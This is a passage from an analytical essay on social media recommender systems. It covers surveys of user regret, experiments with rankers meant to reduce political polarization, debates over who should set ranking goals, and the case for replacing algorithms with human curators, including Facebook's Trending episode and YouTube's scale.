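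The Retentive Relevance data suggest that the tap is not typical. For practical or motivating content, such as learning and DIY, intentions to return correlated fairly strongly, on average, with judgements that a video was worth the time (0.69). For content about subjects such as celebrities, technology and fashion, the average correlation was 0.51. So the danger seems greater with entertainment, where people more often plan to come back for things they don't consider especially worthwhile, or don't plan to come back for things they do.

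All these surveys also collect answers too early to capture reflection. Kuaishou's questionnaire deliberately measures the immediate experience of a video, which its designers distinguish from people's longer-term interests and values. A viewer who answers with one tap while the video is still playing has had no chance to consider what else they might have done with the evening. The answer is useful evidence of satisfaction in the moment, but a platform that reports it as long-term value overstates what it shows.

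### Regret hours or weeks later

Researchers have begun to ask people about whole sessions. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked about their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. Feeling they had stayed longer than intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did, and length mattered much less when the researchers considered both together. Regret was also higher at night, even after they accounted for night sessions being longer.

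People reported their regret and their intentions in the same survey, so someone in a bad mood may have exaggerated both. If the finding holds, though, questions about single videos miss an important source of regret. Asking a little later doesn't seem to help by itself, since delays of up to an hour made no difference to the regret people reported.

In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 17 participants use an app that took a screenshot every five seconds. At the end of the day, participants looked back through their sessions and rated how much they regretted each one. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots by activity. Participants most regretted viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content. They regretted recommended posts more than posts from accounts they followed, and had fewer regrets about messaging and searching. With so few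 volunteers and no random assignment, the study can't show that the recommender caused the regret. People may turn to recommended videos when they are already putting off something else.

A survey several weeks later would probably measure a different kind of regret. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inaction more in the long term. Annoyance about one late night might fade within a month, while regret about an unread book or an unvisited friend might grow. A question under a video is least likely to detect this second kind of regret, because the viewer may not have noticed yet what they missed. After a month, viewers might also realize that something tedious at the time, such as a long video about pensions, had been useful.

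Few people remember a particular clip after a month, so a survey given that late would have to remind them what they had watched or ask about topics and habits. Their answers would be hard to tie to individual videos, so they would be less useful for training a ranking model than for judging an A/B test. A platform could give two random groups different rankings for a month, then show each person a summary of their viewing and ask how much of it they were glad they had watched and how much they regretted.

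Detecting a difference would take a lot of people. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 6,300 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. If only 2% of people answered, the platform would have to ask about 314,000 people per group to detect the larger effect and nearly 8 million to detect the smaller one. Small companies couldn't do this, but Meta's test of its interest model was already large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 at that response rate.

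Nobody seems to have published a survey that asked a random sample of users, weeks later, whether they regretted what a recommender had shown them. Some research comes close. Meta has regularly asked people about bad experiences over the previous seven days, such as bullying or unwanted nudity. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had received a major ranking change and those who had gone without it for six months. That test had the size and duration a regret survey would need, but a feed could waste a lot of someone's time without measurably affecting their well-being, which depends on so much else.

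*YouTube Regrets*, a project from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, notes that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations. But the project relied on volunteers who chose to report videos, and they may have been unusually critical of YouTube. The *YouTube Regrets Report* found that 71% of their reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. That share is unremarkable, since a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time. The more informative finding is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

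The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes an outside survey of regret, which would stop a company from choosing wording that flatters it. Outsiders could draw a random sample of the public, but only the platform can randomly assign rankings and supply accurate viewing histories, so the best version of the survey would need the platform's cooperation. The survey should also include people who stopped using the service during the test, because they may have the most regrets.

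## Ranking to reduce hostility between groups

Even a perfect survey of users' regret would miss harm to other people. Someone can spend an hour reading about how stupid the other party's voters are and still be glad of it a month later. Researchers have therefore begun to test rankings designed to change how groups feel about each other.

### Hostility and disagreement

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45. Ideological polarization is the distance between people's policy positions. Either can exist without the other. For example, two people who agree on most policies can loathe each other because they vote for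 different parties.

The gap shrinks to 40 if this person's rating of the other party rises to 35 or if their rating of their own party drops to 70. Only the first change means they like the other party better.

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the goal of bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which allows productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They stress that this doesn't mean ending conflict or moving everyone to the centre. A feed could meet the goal by showing a fierce argument between a landlord and a tenant over rent control, if each came away understanding the other's reasons.

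Engineers use two computable definitions of bridging content: content that people on opposing sides both value, or content that shows qualities such as curiosity and reasoning. Value to both sides is different from popularity. In a forum of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, a post that every Democrat likes and every Republican dislikes has 80% approval. A post that 60% of each group likes is less popular but much more bridging. X applies this idea in Community Notes, which displays a user-written note on a misleading post only if raters with differing viewpoints found the note helpful. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that puppy videos also please both sides but may do nothing for political debate.

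Showing people more posts from the other side doesn't by itself count as bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research in which this made relations worse, which is plausible if the posts are insults.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 American adults that ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that changed their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds without the platforms' involvement. When someone opened a feed, the extension typically fetched the first 50 or so posts and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts, and the extension displayed the result. The control group's posts were also sent to the server but came back unchanged after the same half-second delay,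 so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

The extension randomly assigned two sevenths of the participants to the control group and one seventh to each of five rankers.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | How it scored posts |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Average of six scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity |
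| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | The same average, minus a penalty for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political 20% of posts | How far a post defied political stereotypes, or how far the reader would agree with its source but not its content (or the reverse) |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about political or social issues, and added more if they made up less than 15% of the feed | Predicted appeal to an average Democrat and an average Republican, from 1 to 5, with at least 3 required from both |
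| Add News | Added news posts, up to 15% of the feed | Similarity to what the person usually saw, among posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum |

The scores for the two reordering rankers came from Perspective API, a Google service that estimates qualities of a text. Suppose a furious but well-argued post about a personal experience averages 0.55 on the six bridging qualities, and a calmer post averages 0.50. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts a penalty. If the penalty is 0.39 for the furious post and 0.05 for the calmer one, their scores become 0.16 and 0.45, and the calmer post comes first.

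Language models scored posts for Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval. The instructions for Challenging Stereotypes gave examples of surprising content, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California, or a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. Diverse Approval applied only to posts on political or social issues, which excluded content such as posts about puppies.

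### What the rankers changed

The researchers surveyed participants at sign-up, in the week before the November election, and in the week before the January inauguration. Their polarization index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by about 1.5 degrees.

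The fall in the index came about equally from people feeling warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Feeling cooler towards their own party could be an improvement if blind loyalty is part of the problem, but most people would not call it less hostility.

In the table below, an asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level. The last three columns show the change in minutes of active use per day.

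| Ranker | Polarization index | Reported experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
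| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had significant effects on polarization individually. Stray and colleagues suggest that demoting outrage may matter as well as promoting constructive posts, since "Uprank Bridging" did not have a significant effect without the penalty for toxic posts. But the difference between the two bridging rankers could easily be chance. It is odd that "Add News" worked, because it was designed to increase people's knowledge of the news and didn't.

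Users' reported experiences got slightly worse. The index of these experiences covered whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, had a meaningful connection with others, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues think news may be depressing, people may dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, or the two rankers may have displaced posts people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post announcing the results, adds that the team didn't really have time to test the rankers on users beforehand.

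General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment found no significant change in well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it.

Overall use changed by about −7% on Facebook, +11% on X and −11% on Reddit. These changes are small in minutes because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in the browsers that the extension monitored. Companies report gains of well under 1% from their language-model recommenders as successes, so a 7% loss would be very large for Facebook. The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, fits the X result much better than the Facebook one. Nobody knows why the results differed between platforms.

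The overall figures for time also look strange. They are almost identical to the paper's separate figures for the two Perspective-based rankers combined, while a simple average of all five rankers would give smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The researchers' statistical model doesn't have to match a simple average, but the results for individual rankers are a safer guide. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth, so the overall increase there was not a general effect of bridging.

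### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), and *Science* published the results in 2025. They recruited American X users whose feeds contained some politics, and 1,256 completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. A browser extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week.

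A language model checked every political post for eight features:

- hostility towards the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep socially distant from the other side
- biased judgements of politicized facts

A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these. About one post in ten did.

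In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them. The day after it ended, these participants rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Ratings of the other party were then 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the warming effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Still, the 23% increase in exposure seems to have changed ratings about as much as the 91% reduction did, possibly because the inserted posts were more prominent or worse than what people usually saw.

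While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule out a substantial drop. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences, 16% fewer likes and 38% fewer reshares, could be due to chance.

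In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, praises the study's design but says the effects might fade or build up over time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect over a much longer period, but with different rankers. Its estimate also combines the surveys from before the election and before the inauguration, so it doesn't show whether the effect was growing or shrinking.

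### How much weight the results can bear

A change of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. If scores on the index follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group will be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. Stray and colleagues correctly say that the 1.5-degree change would reverse about two and a half years of the average increase in American polarization, but that is mostly because the average has risen so slowly.

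They also describe their result as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the parties, while the 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone. The change in warmth towards the other party in the larger experiment was probably below 1.5 degrees.

The fall in polarization could be a fluke, but a small real effect seems more likely. The thermometer result narrowly misses statistical significance when taken separately from the friendship questions. The researchers also examined eight survey outcomes, and after a strict correction for testing that many, the worsening in people's experiences would still be significant but the fall in polarization would not. But they had named polarization as a main outcome before the experiment began, and all five rankers moved it in the same direction. The result also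 fits Piccardi and colleagues' findings and an earlier Facebook experiment, in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side reduced the gap by about one degree.

Many people dropped out of the study. In its preregistered plan, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team expected about 15,000 participants and hoped to keep up to 12,000 until the last survey. 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 completed the last survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, which makes the comparison between the groups more trustworthy, but those who stayed may not be typical of those who left, let alone of social media users in general.

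The sample was also 62% Democrats or people who leaned Democratic. This seems to matter less for the main result, because polarization fell by similar amounts among Democrats (0.026) and everyone else (0.032). News knowledge may be an exception, since it fell by about 0.15 standard deviations among people who weren't Democrats. With so many subgroup comparisons, this may be chance, but a platform would want to check before giving everyone the same ranker.

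It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimated effect was only 0.015 and not significant. That group was about half the size of the full sample, so the effect on Facebook and Reddit users could be zero or as large as the overall effect.

Stray and colleagues argue that such a ranker would have a bigger effect if a platform adopted it for everyone. Their extension didn't work on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds there. People who become less hostile may also share fewer hostile posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. Politicians, journalists and other creators might change what they post if different kinds of posts ranked highly. A ranker can also run indefinitely, while the effects of most other methods fade. A review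 of those methods, mostly one-off exercises, found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees.

The point about phones is convincing because the experiment changed only part of what people saw. The predictions about friends and creators are plausible but untested. Creators could learn to fake the rewarded qualities, for example by opening every attack with a touching personal story. They might also respond less than expected, like the congressional candidates who kept to their usual topics although divisive ones got more engagement. If a ranker makes the feed slightly less pleasant, as Add News seems to have done, some people will leave for a platform without such a ranker.

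The earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that replaced ranking with newest-first order, found no effect on polarization. The Challenge's announcement attributes this to the changes they tested, such as limiting reshares or showing less from like-minded sources, none of which selected for bridging content. That explanation fits the evidence, but the experiments could also easily have missed real effects this small.

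### Who chooses the goal

All of these rankers depend on someone's idea of what public argument should be like. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic lowers posts that express moral outrage, which would include many posts about a police killing or a corrupt judge. Piccardi and colleagues count opposition to bipartisan cooperation as one sign of hostility, though a voter who thinks a bill is dangerous has good reason to want their party to block it. Challenging Stereotypes screened out strongly partisan posts from both ends of the spectrum, so socialists and hard-line conservatives could both object. Choices like these could shift power, even unintentionally, because movements that want large changes often rely on anger, while people who are content with things as they are can more easily stay polite.

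The people who made these choices were mostly academics. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a panel of expert judges scored the finalists in a contest with $60,000 in prize money. Three of the rankers came from that contest, and the research team picked the two that use Perspective API. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, helped pay for testing those two. It would be strange to set the rules for everyone's feed this way, though the process is reasonable for an experiment with volunteers.

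Hostility can also be deserved. If a party tried to overturn an election, colder feelings towards it might be a sensible response, and a ranker that warmed them would do harm. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict more constructive, not enforce consensus. But thermometer ratings don't show whether hostility comes from prejudice or a justified grievance. They also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization weakens democratic norms or leads to violence, and their own rankers didn't change support for violence. So the case for using rankers to warm feelings rests partly on benefits that nobody has yet measured.

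As with paternalism, one reply is that engagement ranking isn't neutral either. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports a finding that X's algorithm favours posts meant to make people angry. But the faults of the current ranking don't give Meta, or a panel of academics, the authority to choose its replacement.

Another reply is to let users decide. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a library of 78 values, drawn from many sources, and lets people pick the ones they want more of in their feeds. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a later tool from the same line of research as the Challenge, which lets users of the social network Bluesky set the balance between engagement and constructiveness with sliders. This answers the charge that experts are imposing their values, but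 it suits personal goals better than social ones. Someone who enjoys attacks on the other party has little reason to choose to see fewer of them, and the people under attack have no say. Ovadya and Thorburn compare divisive content to what economists call an externality, a harm that falls on others. When individuals are left to choose for themselves, they usually produce too much of this kind of harm.

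Diverse approval could avoid some of these problems. If a platform promoted what both sides valued, neither side could impose its taste on the other, and the company wouldn't need its own definition of a good argument. Someone would still have to decide which sides count. Party is an obvious choice in the United States, but the divisions that matter in Lagos or Karachi are different, and a small minority may not belong to either of the two largest groups. The Challenge wasn't a full test of the idea, because its Diverse Approval ranker used a language model's predictions about average partisans, which the team hadn't systematically validated. That ranker also had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of the five.

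A platform could instead put the question to randomly chosen citizens, giving them impartial facilitators and time to deliberate. Ovadya and Thorburn note that such groups have considered abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. This seems the most defensible way to set a goal that affects everyone, though a company would still control how faithfully its engineers implemented it.

Whoever sets the goal also needs software that can recognize it in a post, and the software's owner can change or withdraw that software. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close on December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users who need to switch to something else. After that, anyone who wants to run the two Perspective-based rankers will need new classifiers, which may distinguish anger from abuse differently.

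## The argument that human curators should replace algorithms

Some critics think people, rather than software, should choose what others see. The best-known book on this side is *Filterworld* (2024) by Kyle Chayka, a staff writer at the New Yorker. Chayka argues that recommenders have made culture more uniform, and he wants people to return to DJs, museum curators, librarians and booksellers. Liz Pelly, a music journalist who wrote a book about Spotify, shares many of his complaints.

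Neither of them sets out a complete case for getting rid of recommenders, but their claims fit together into one:

1. Recommenders measure attention and have no measure of quality.
2. People can judge quality, put a work in context and give reasons for choosing it.
3. The public can hold people to account for what they choose.
4. Human judgement can cover enough material for enough different tastes.
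5. Human curators have better incentives.

So human curators should replace recommenders.

### Attention and quality

In On the Media's *Micah Speaks To Kyle Chayka About The Filter World*, a 2024 radio interview, Chayka says that recommendation algorithms have no essential measure of quality, only a record of what people listened to more and what they listened to less. Software can count a thumbs up, but it can't conclude that Bach is better than Mozart. Pelly told the public broadcaster KQED that music people like differs from music they are statistically unlikely to skip. A bland track can do well by the second standard because someone half listening has little reason to skip it.

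A review of Chayka's book in the Sydney Review of Books retells his example of the indie band Galaxie 500, whose song "Strange" was a loose parody of more popular music and sounds like nothing else they made. Spotify's system promoted it far more than their other songs. Chayka and the band's drummer suspect that it reached people who like 1980s heavy metal ballads. If so, the system treated a parody as the real thing. The band earned some money but found the success empty, though nobody seems to have asked the new listeners whether they enjoyed the song.

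However, recommenders can learn from more than attention. Poynter (2016) reported that Facebook was already having people rate stories from one to five for how informative they were, and using the ratings to predict what each user would find informative. The survey-based systems described earlier do something similar with interest and satisfaction.

Chayka could reply that approval isn't quality either, since millions of people can enjoy a bad song. That is true, but critics can't measure quality either, and they disagree about Bach and Mozart too. A good critic has long experience of the subject and time to think about it, which most survey respondents lack. That makes the critic's opinion more valuable for some purposes, but a platform could collect critics' opinions and train a recommender to predict them. The premise is therefore a good objection to learning only from behaviour, but a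 weaker objection to using software at all.

### Context, reasons and company

Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Chayka for On the Media, remembers hearing a 30-minute Indian raga on non-commercial radio, a kind of music he had never come across before. At the end, someone explained why it was interesting, and he became curious to hear more. A recommendation system designed to avoid skips would probably not have played him half an hour of unfamiliar music. The station could take that risk partly because its listeners expected someone to have chosen the piece for a reason.

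Chayka thinks curators create meaning by choosing what to put side by side. *Drowning in Mediocre Data*, Brown's 2024 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes him as saying that this work should be left to people with deep knowledge of a subject or a passion for it. A recommender also puts things side by side, but usually because similar people responded to both, and a listener can't learn from that what connects them.

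Miguel Gomez, who ran a video shop outside Philadelphia until 2021, gives two examples of human recommendations in WHYY's *‘Peak algorithm’*. He once suggested *Rubin & Ed*, a comedy about a man crossing a desert to bury his cat, to a customer who usually rented art-house films, and she loved it. A colleague recommended *Koyaanisqatsi*, an experimental film with no plot, dialogue or characters, to almost every customer, including parents choosing a film for a child's sleepover. Gomez is fond of both stories, but the second shows that someone with strong tastes may not pay much attention to other people's.

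Stories like these are also poor evidence of how often human recommendations succeed. People remember the film that surprised them and forget the ones they returned half watched, and video shops didn't run controlled tests of their recommendations. Reason's *Filterworld Is a Confused Critique of Algorithms*, a hostile review, criticizes Chayka for arguing by anecdote and repeatedly leaving readers to ask "compared to what?" The complaint is fair, though an experiment at a German news site has since compared an editor's choices with an algorithm's.

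Software can also talk about its recommendations. Spotify's AI DJ introduces songs in a synthetic voice, and a language model could probably describe a raga decently. But even an accurate description may not explain why the system picked the music, which may be because similar listeners didn't skip it. Human DJs can also misdescribe their reasons, but a regular listener can at least question a DJ about a choice and learn which of the DJ's enthusiasms to ignore.

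In NAB Amplify, Chayka answers the charge of elitism by saying that tastemaking is about creating a human connection around a piece of culture. Software couldn't provide that connection, so a listener who wants it would find a machine a poor substitute for a favourite DJ, even if both picked exactly the same records. This is probably the best reason to think machines shouldn't curate at all, but it applies only when people want that connection. Someone looking for a video on how to fix a leaking boiler, for example, is unlikely to care who or what found it.

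### Facebook's Trending editors

In 2016, Facebook faced public questions about the human curators of its Trending section, which had listed popular news topics since 2014. Software proposed the topics, and a team of people approved them and wrote short descriptions.

On May 9, Gizmodo published allegations that the contractors who did this work regularly suppressed conservative stories, according to Quartz's *Facebook says an investigation of its trending topics finds “no evidence of systematic political bias”*. Senator John Thune, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for an explanation. Facebook interviewed current and former reviewers, read their guidelines and analysed their decisions.

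The company's general counsel published the results two weeks later (Stretch, 2016, *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics*). Reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. Facebook couldn't substantiate any of the specific allegations, but it also couldn't rule out isolated or unintentional bias. Reviewers could still have been biased despite the equal approval rates if one side's proposed topics had been more newsworthy.

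The inquiry did reveal a less partisan bias. An old guideline had excluded a topic unless one of the first 12 posts about it came from a news organization, a primary source or a verified account. According to The Hill's *Facebook: Trending feature may have favored mainstream media*, Facebook admitted that this might have delayed or kept out topics that major outlets hadn't covered. The company had already changed that rule, and it then also stopped using lists of news outlets to judge a topic's importance. Thune welcomed Facebook's openness and said Trending had clearly relied on human judgement more than the company had acknowledged (Senate Commerce Committee, *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*).

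Accountability partly worked, because outsiders learned the rules and Facebook changed some of them. But Facebook had investigated itself, and the reviewers who took most of the blame hadn't designed the system they worked in.

In late August Facebook laid off the 26 people who ran the feature, 19 curators and seven copyeditors. Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously* quotes an Atlantic writer who thought the company was trying to avoid editorial responsibility. In its own notice, *Search FYI*, Facebook instead said that it couldn't offer Trending to many more people if staff had to summarise every topic by hand, but also that automation would let its team make fewer individual decisions. The remaining staff would still check that topics referred to real events, so that #lunch didn't trend every day at noon.

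Two days after the layoffs, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. It later featured a hoax site's article claiming that controlled explosions had brought down the World Trade Center, as Ingram (2016) recounts in *Facebook Still Has a Fake News Problem*. The Washington Post then recorded the trending stories every hour from August 31 to September 22 and found five that were indisputably fake and three that were profoundly inaccurate, or about one every three days.

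These failures suggest that the editors had been catching things the software missed, and a former member of the team told the Post that the failures were entirely predictable. The Post had no matching count from before the layoffs, so it is unclear how much worse things got. People were still checking topics when the Kelly story appeared, which means that the systems before and after the layoffs both combined people and software. The episode therefore doesn't show how people or software would have done alone.

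The change also did not remove bias. Fortune (2016) pointed out at the time that any choice of what is newsworthy excludes something, whether a person or a program makes it. In January 2017 Facebook changed the program to rank a topic by how many publishers were covering it, rather than by engagement with a single article (Cathcart, 2017, *Continuing Our Updates to Trending*). It also gave everyone in a region the same list. This made press coverage a test of importance again, eight months after Facebook had stopped consulting its lists of outlets, though software now applied the test.

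Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, says that people found it less and less useful and that it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers. By then it had reached only five countries, despite the hope that automation would bring it to more people.

The episode supports the idea that people are easier to hold to account than software, but this also gave Facebook a reason to remove its editors. Once a formula chose the stories, critics had nobody in particular to accuse of burying one. Human curation therefore keeps this advantage only if people outside the company insist on it, and they could equally insist that the engineers who choose a recommender's weights explain their choices.

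### Watching everything on YouTube

The usual objection to human curation is that there is far too much material. YouTube's users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, according to Hale (2019), in *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube*. The calculation is simple:

500 hours × 60 minutes × 24 hours = 720,000 hours of video a day

720,000 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift = 90,000 people

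YouTube would need 90,000 people on duty each day, working without breaks, to watch that day's uploads once. If everyone worked five days a week, it would need 126,000 people in total.

The 500-hour figure is old. YouTube last repeated it in February 2023, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer's *53 YouTube Statistics Marketers Need to Know in 2026*. YouTube now says on its press page that people upload over 20 million videos a day, but doesn't say how long they are. The number of curators therefore depends on the average length:

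| Average length of a new video | Hours uploaded per day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 333,000 | 42,000 |
| 2.16 minutes | 720,000 | 90,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,667,000 | 208,000 |

The middle row shows the average length at which the old and new figures would agree.

This would be expensive, but perhaps less so than you'd expect. If each of the 126,000 people cost $50,000 a year, the total would be $6.3 billion, about a tenth of YouTube's revenue in 2025.

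Using the results is a harder problem. Each viewing produces one opinion, which may come from the wrong person, since someone who doesn't speak Tamil can't judge a Tamil comedy. Then somebody has to turn 20 million opinions a day into a page for each visitor. If YouTube used software to match those opinions to people's interests, it would have built another recommender that uses much more expensive data.

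### Why a bookseller doesn't need to read everything

Booksellers don't need to read every new book to fill a table with good ones. They rely on reviews, catalogues, colleagues and customers. In *Filterworld*, Chayka contrasts McNally Jackson, a New York bookshop where staff choose which books to display on the tables, with a shop that Amazon ran in Washington. The Amazon shop labelled books with their rank on its website and had sections for bestsellers and for books rated above four and a half stars. Chayka found its selection homogeneous and boring, although Amazon had far more data than McNally Jackson.

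Curators could ignore most of YouTube too. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) drew random samples of its videos for *TubeStats and TokStats* and found that many uploaders don't seem to want a wide audience. A video with 1,000 views is in roughly the top tenth. Half of all videos have 39 views or fewer, according to *How big is YouTube?*, a post by Ethan Zuckerman, one of the researchers. He adds that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000 views, so its recommender also passes over most of the collection.

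If curators watched only a tenth of new uploads, and these were of average length, the 90,000 shifts would fall to 9,000. They could reduce the work further by watching only established channels. Pew Research Center (2019) identified 43,770 channels with large numbers of subscribers, which posted 48,486 hours of video in the first week of 2019. About 1,200 people could watch all of that in a 40-hour week.

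Curators who watch only what is already popular would rarely discover anyone, because they leave the first selection to the audience and to the recommender that helped those channels grow. In its early years, YouTube paid a team of "coolhunters" to find videos. Mia Quagliarello, who led them from 2006, told WHYY that they looked for videos that weren't yet popular but deserved to be. One of their finds was a 79-year-old Englishman talking about his life. The coolhunters belonged to the communities they covered. The person looking for comedy, for example, also made comedy videos and knew other comedians.

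Booksellers have help that the coolhunters lacked, because agents and publishers have usually turned down many other manuscripts before a book reaches a shop's catalogue. YouTube has no such stage, so a curator there needs another way to find the few videos worth considering, such as scouts, viewers' nominations or software. Some booksellers already combine their own judgement with information from social media feeds. Hannah Oliver Depp of Loyalty Books, another Washington shop, follows what is popular on social media and then chooses stock to balance it, because she finds the books that become popular there too similar.

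The bookseller's method can therefore produce a good selection from a huge collection, but that selection doesn't include something for every kind of viewer. A table holds perhaps a hundred books, and customers with other interests have to search for themselves.

### Platforms for a billion people

Chayka has a more radical answer to the problem of scale. He told WHYY that platforms like Facebook and TikTok shouldn't serve a billion people, because they do too much harm and make culture too uniform. He would rather go back to smaller services and individual voices. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), he said the internet had passed "peak platform" and named Substack, Patreon and Discord as offering more direct connections.

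On this view, the 90,000 shifts are a reason to have smaller platforms rather than an objection to human curation. A film service with a few thousand titles doesn't need a huge staff to watch them. Chayka's answer is consistent, but it changes the question from who should run the feed to whether the feed should exist. He therefore needs to show that people would be better off without the large platforms.

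Some people with rare interests would lose out on smaller platforms. If one person in 100,000 is interested in restoring a certain make of typewriter, a platform with a billion users has about 10,000 of these people, while one with 100,000 users probably has one. Specialist forums can bring them together, but only if they know to look. Chayka himself gives an example of what a big platform can do. City pop, a bright, danceable style of Japanese music from the 1970s and 1980s, was largely forgotten until some DJs took it up in the 2000s. They needed YouTube's recommender to bring it to a large American audience, which happened well before record executives noticed.

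Small services also tend to charge. Chayka recommends paying DJs, designers and other curators directly, and admits that this costs more than a Spotify subscription and doesn't come with endless music. That would be a good exchange for many of his readers, but not for a teenager with no money. His recommendation also offers little guidance to existing large platforms. In Pini's *How algorithms flattened culture*, a later interview, Chayka says the era of massive platforms has disintegrated, but YouTube still reports billions of users a month.

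### Do Chayka's critics have a point?

Several reviewers accuse Chayka of idealizing the people who curated culture before algorithms did. The Sydney Review of Books reviewer finds his faith in human tastemakers strange after a decade of public anger about gatekeepers. She or he prefers staff picks to Amazon's labels, but complains about booksellers who promote their former colleagues' books, and notes that all booksellers are trying to sell something. Brown wants more about the long history of commercial influence on taste, and mentions the Monkees and Milli Vanilli as artists whom powerful people promoted for their own purposes.

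Chayka concedes much of this. He told On the Media that the old gatekeepers included executives and DJs who might take bribes, and that he doesn't consider their power inherently good. Still, he compares the best human curators with ordinary recommendations. An independent DJ who plays a raga and explains it is better than a dull Spotify queue, but most radio listeners in 1990 weren't hearing ragas. It would be fairer to compare the queue with a Top 40 station that played the same hits every few hours.

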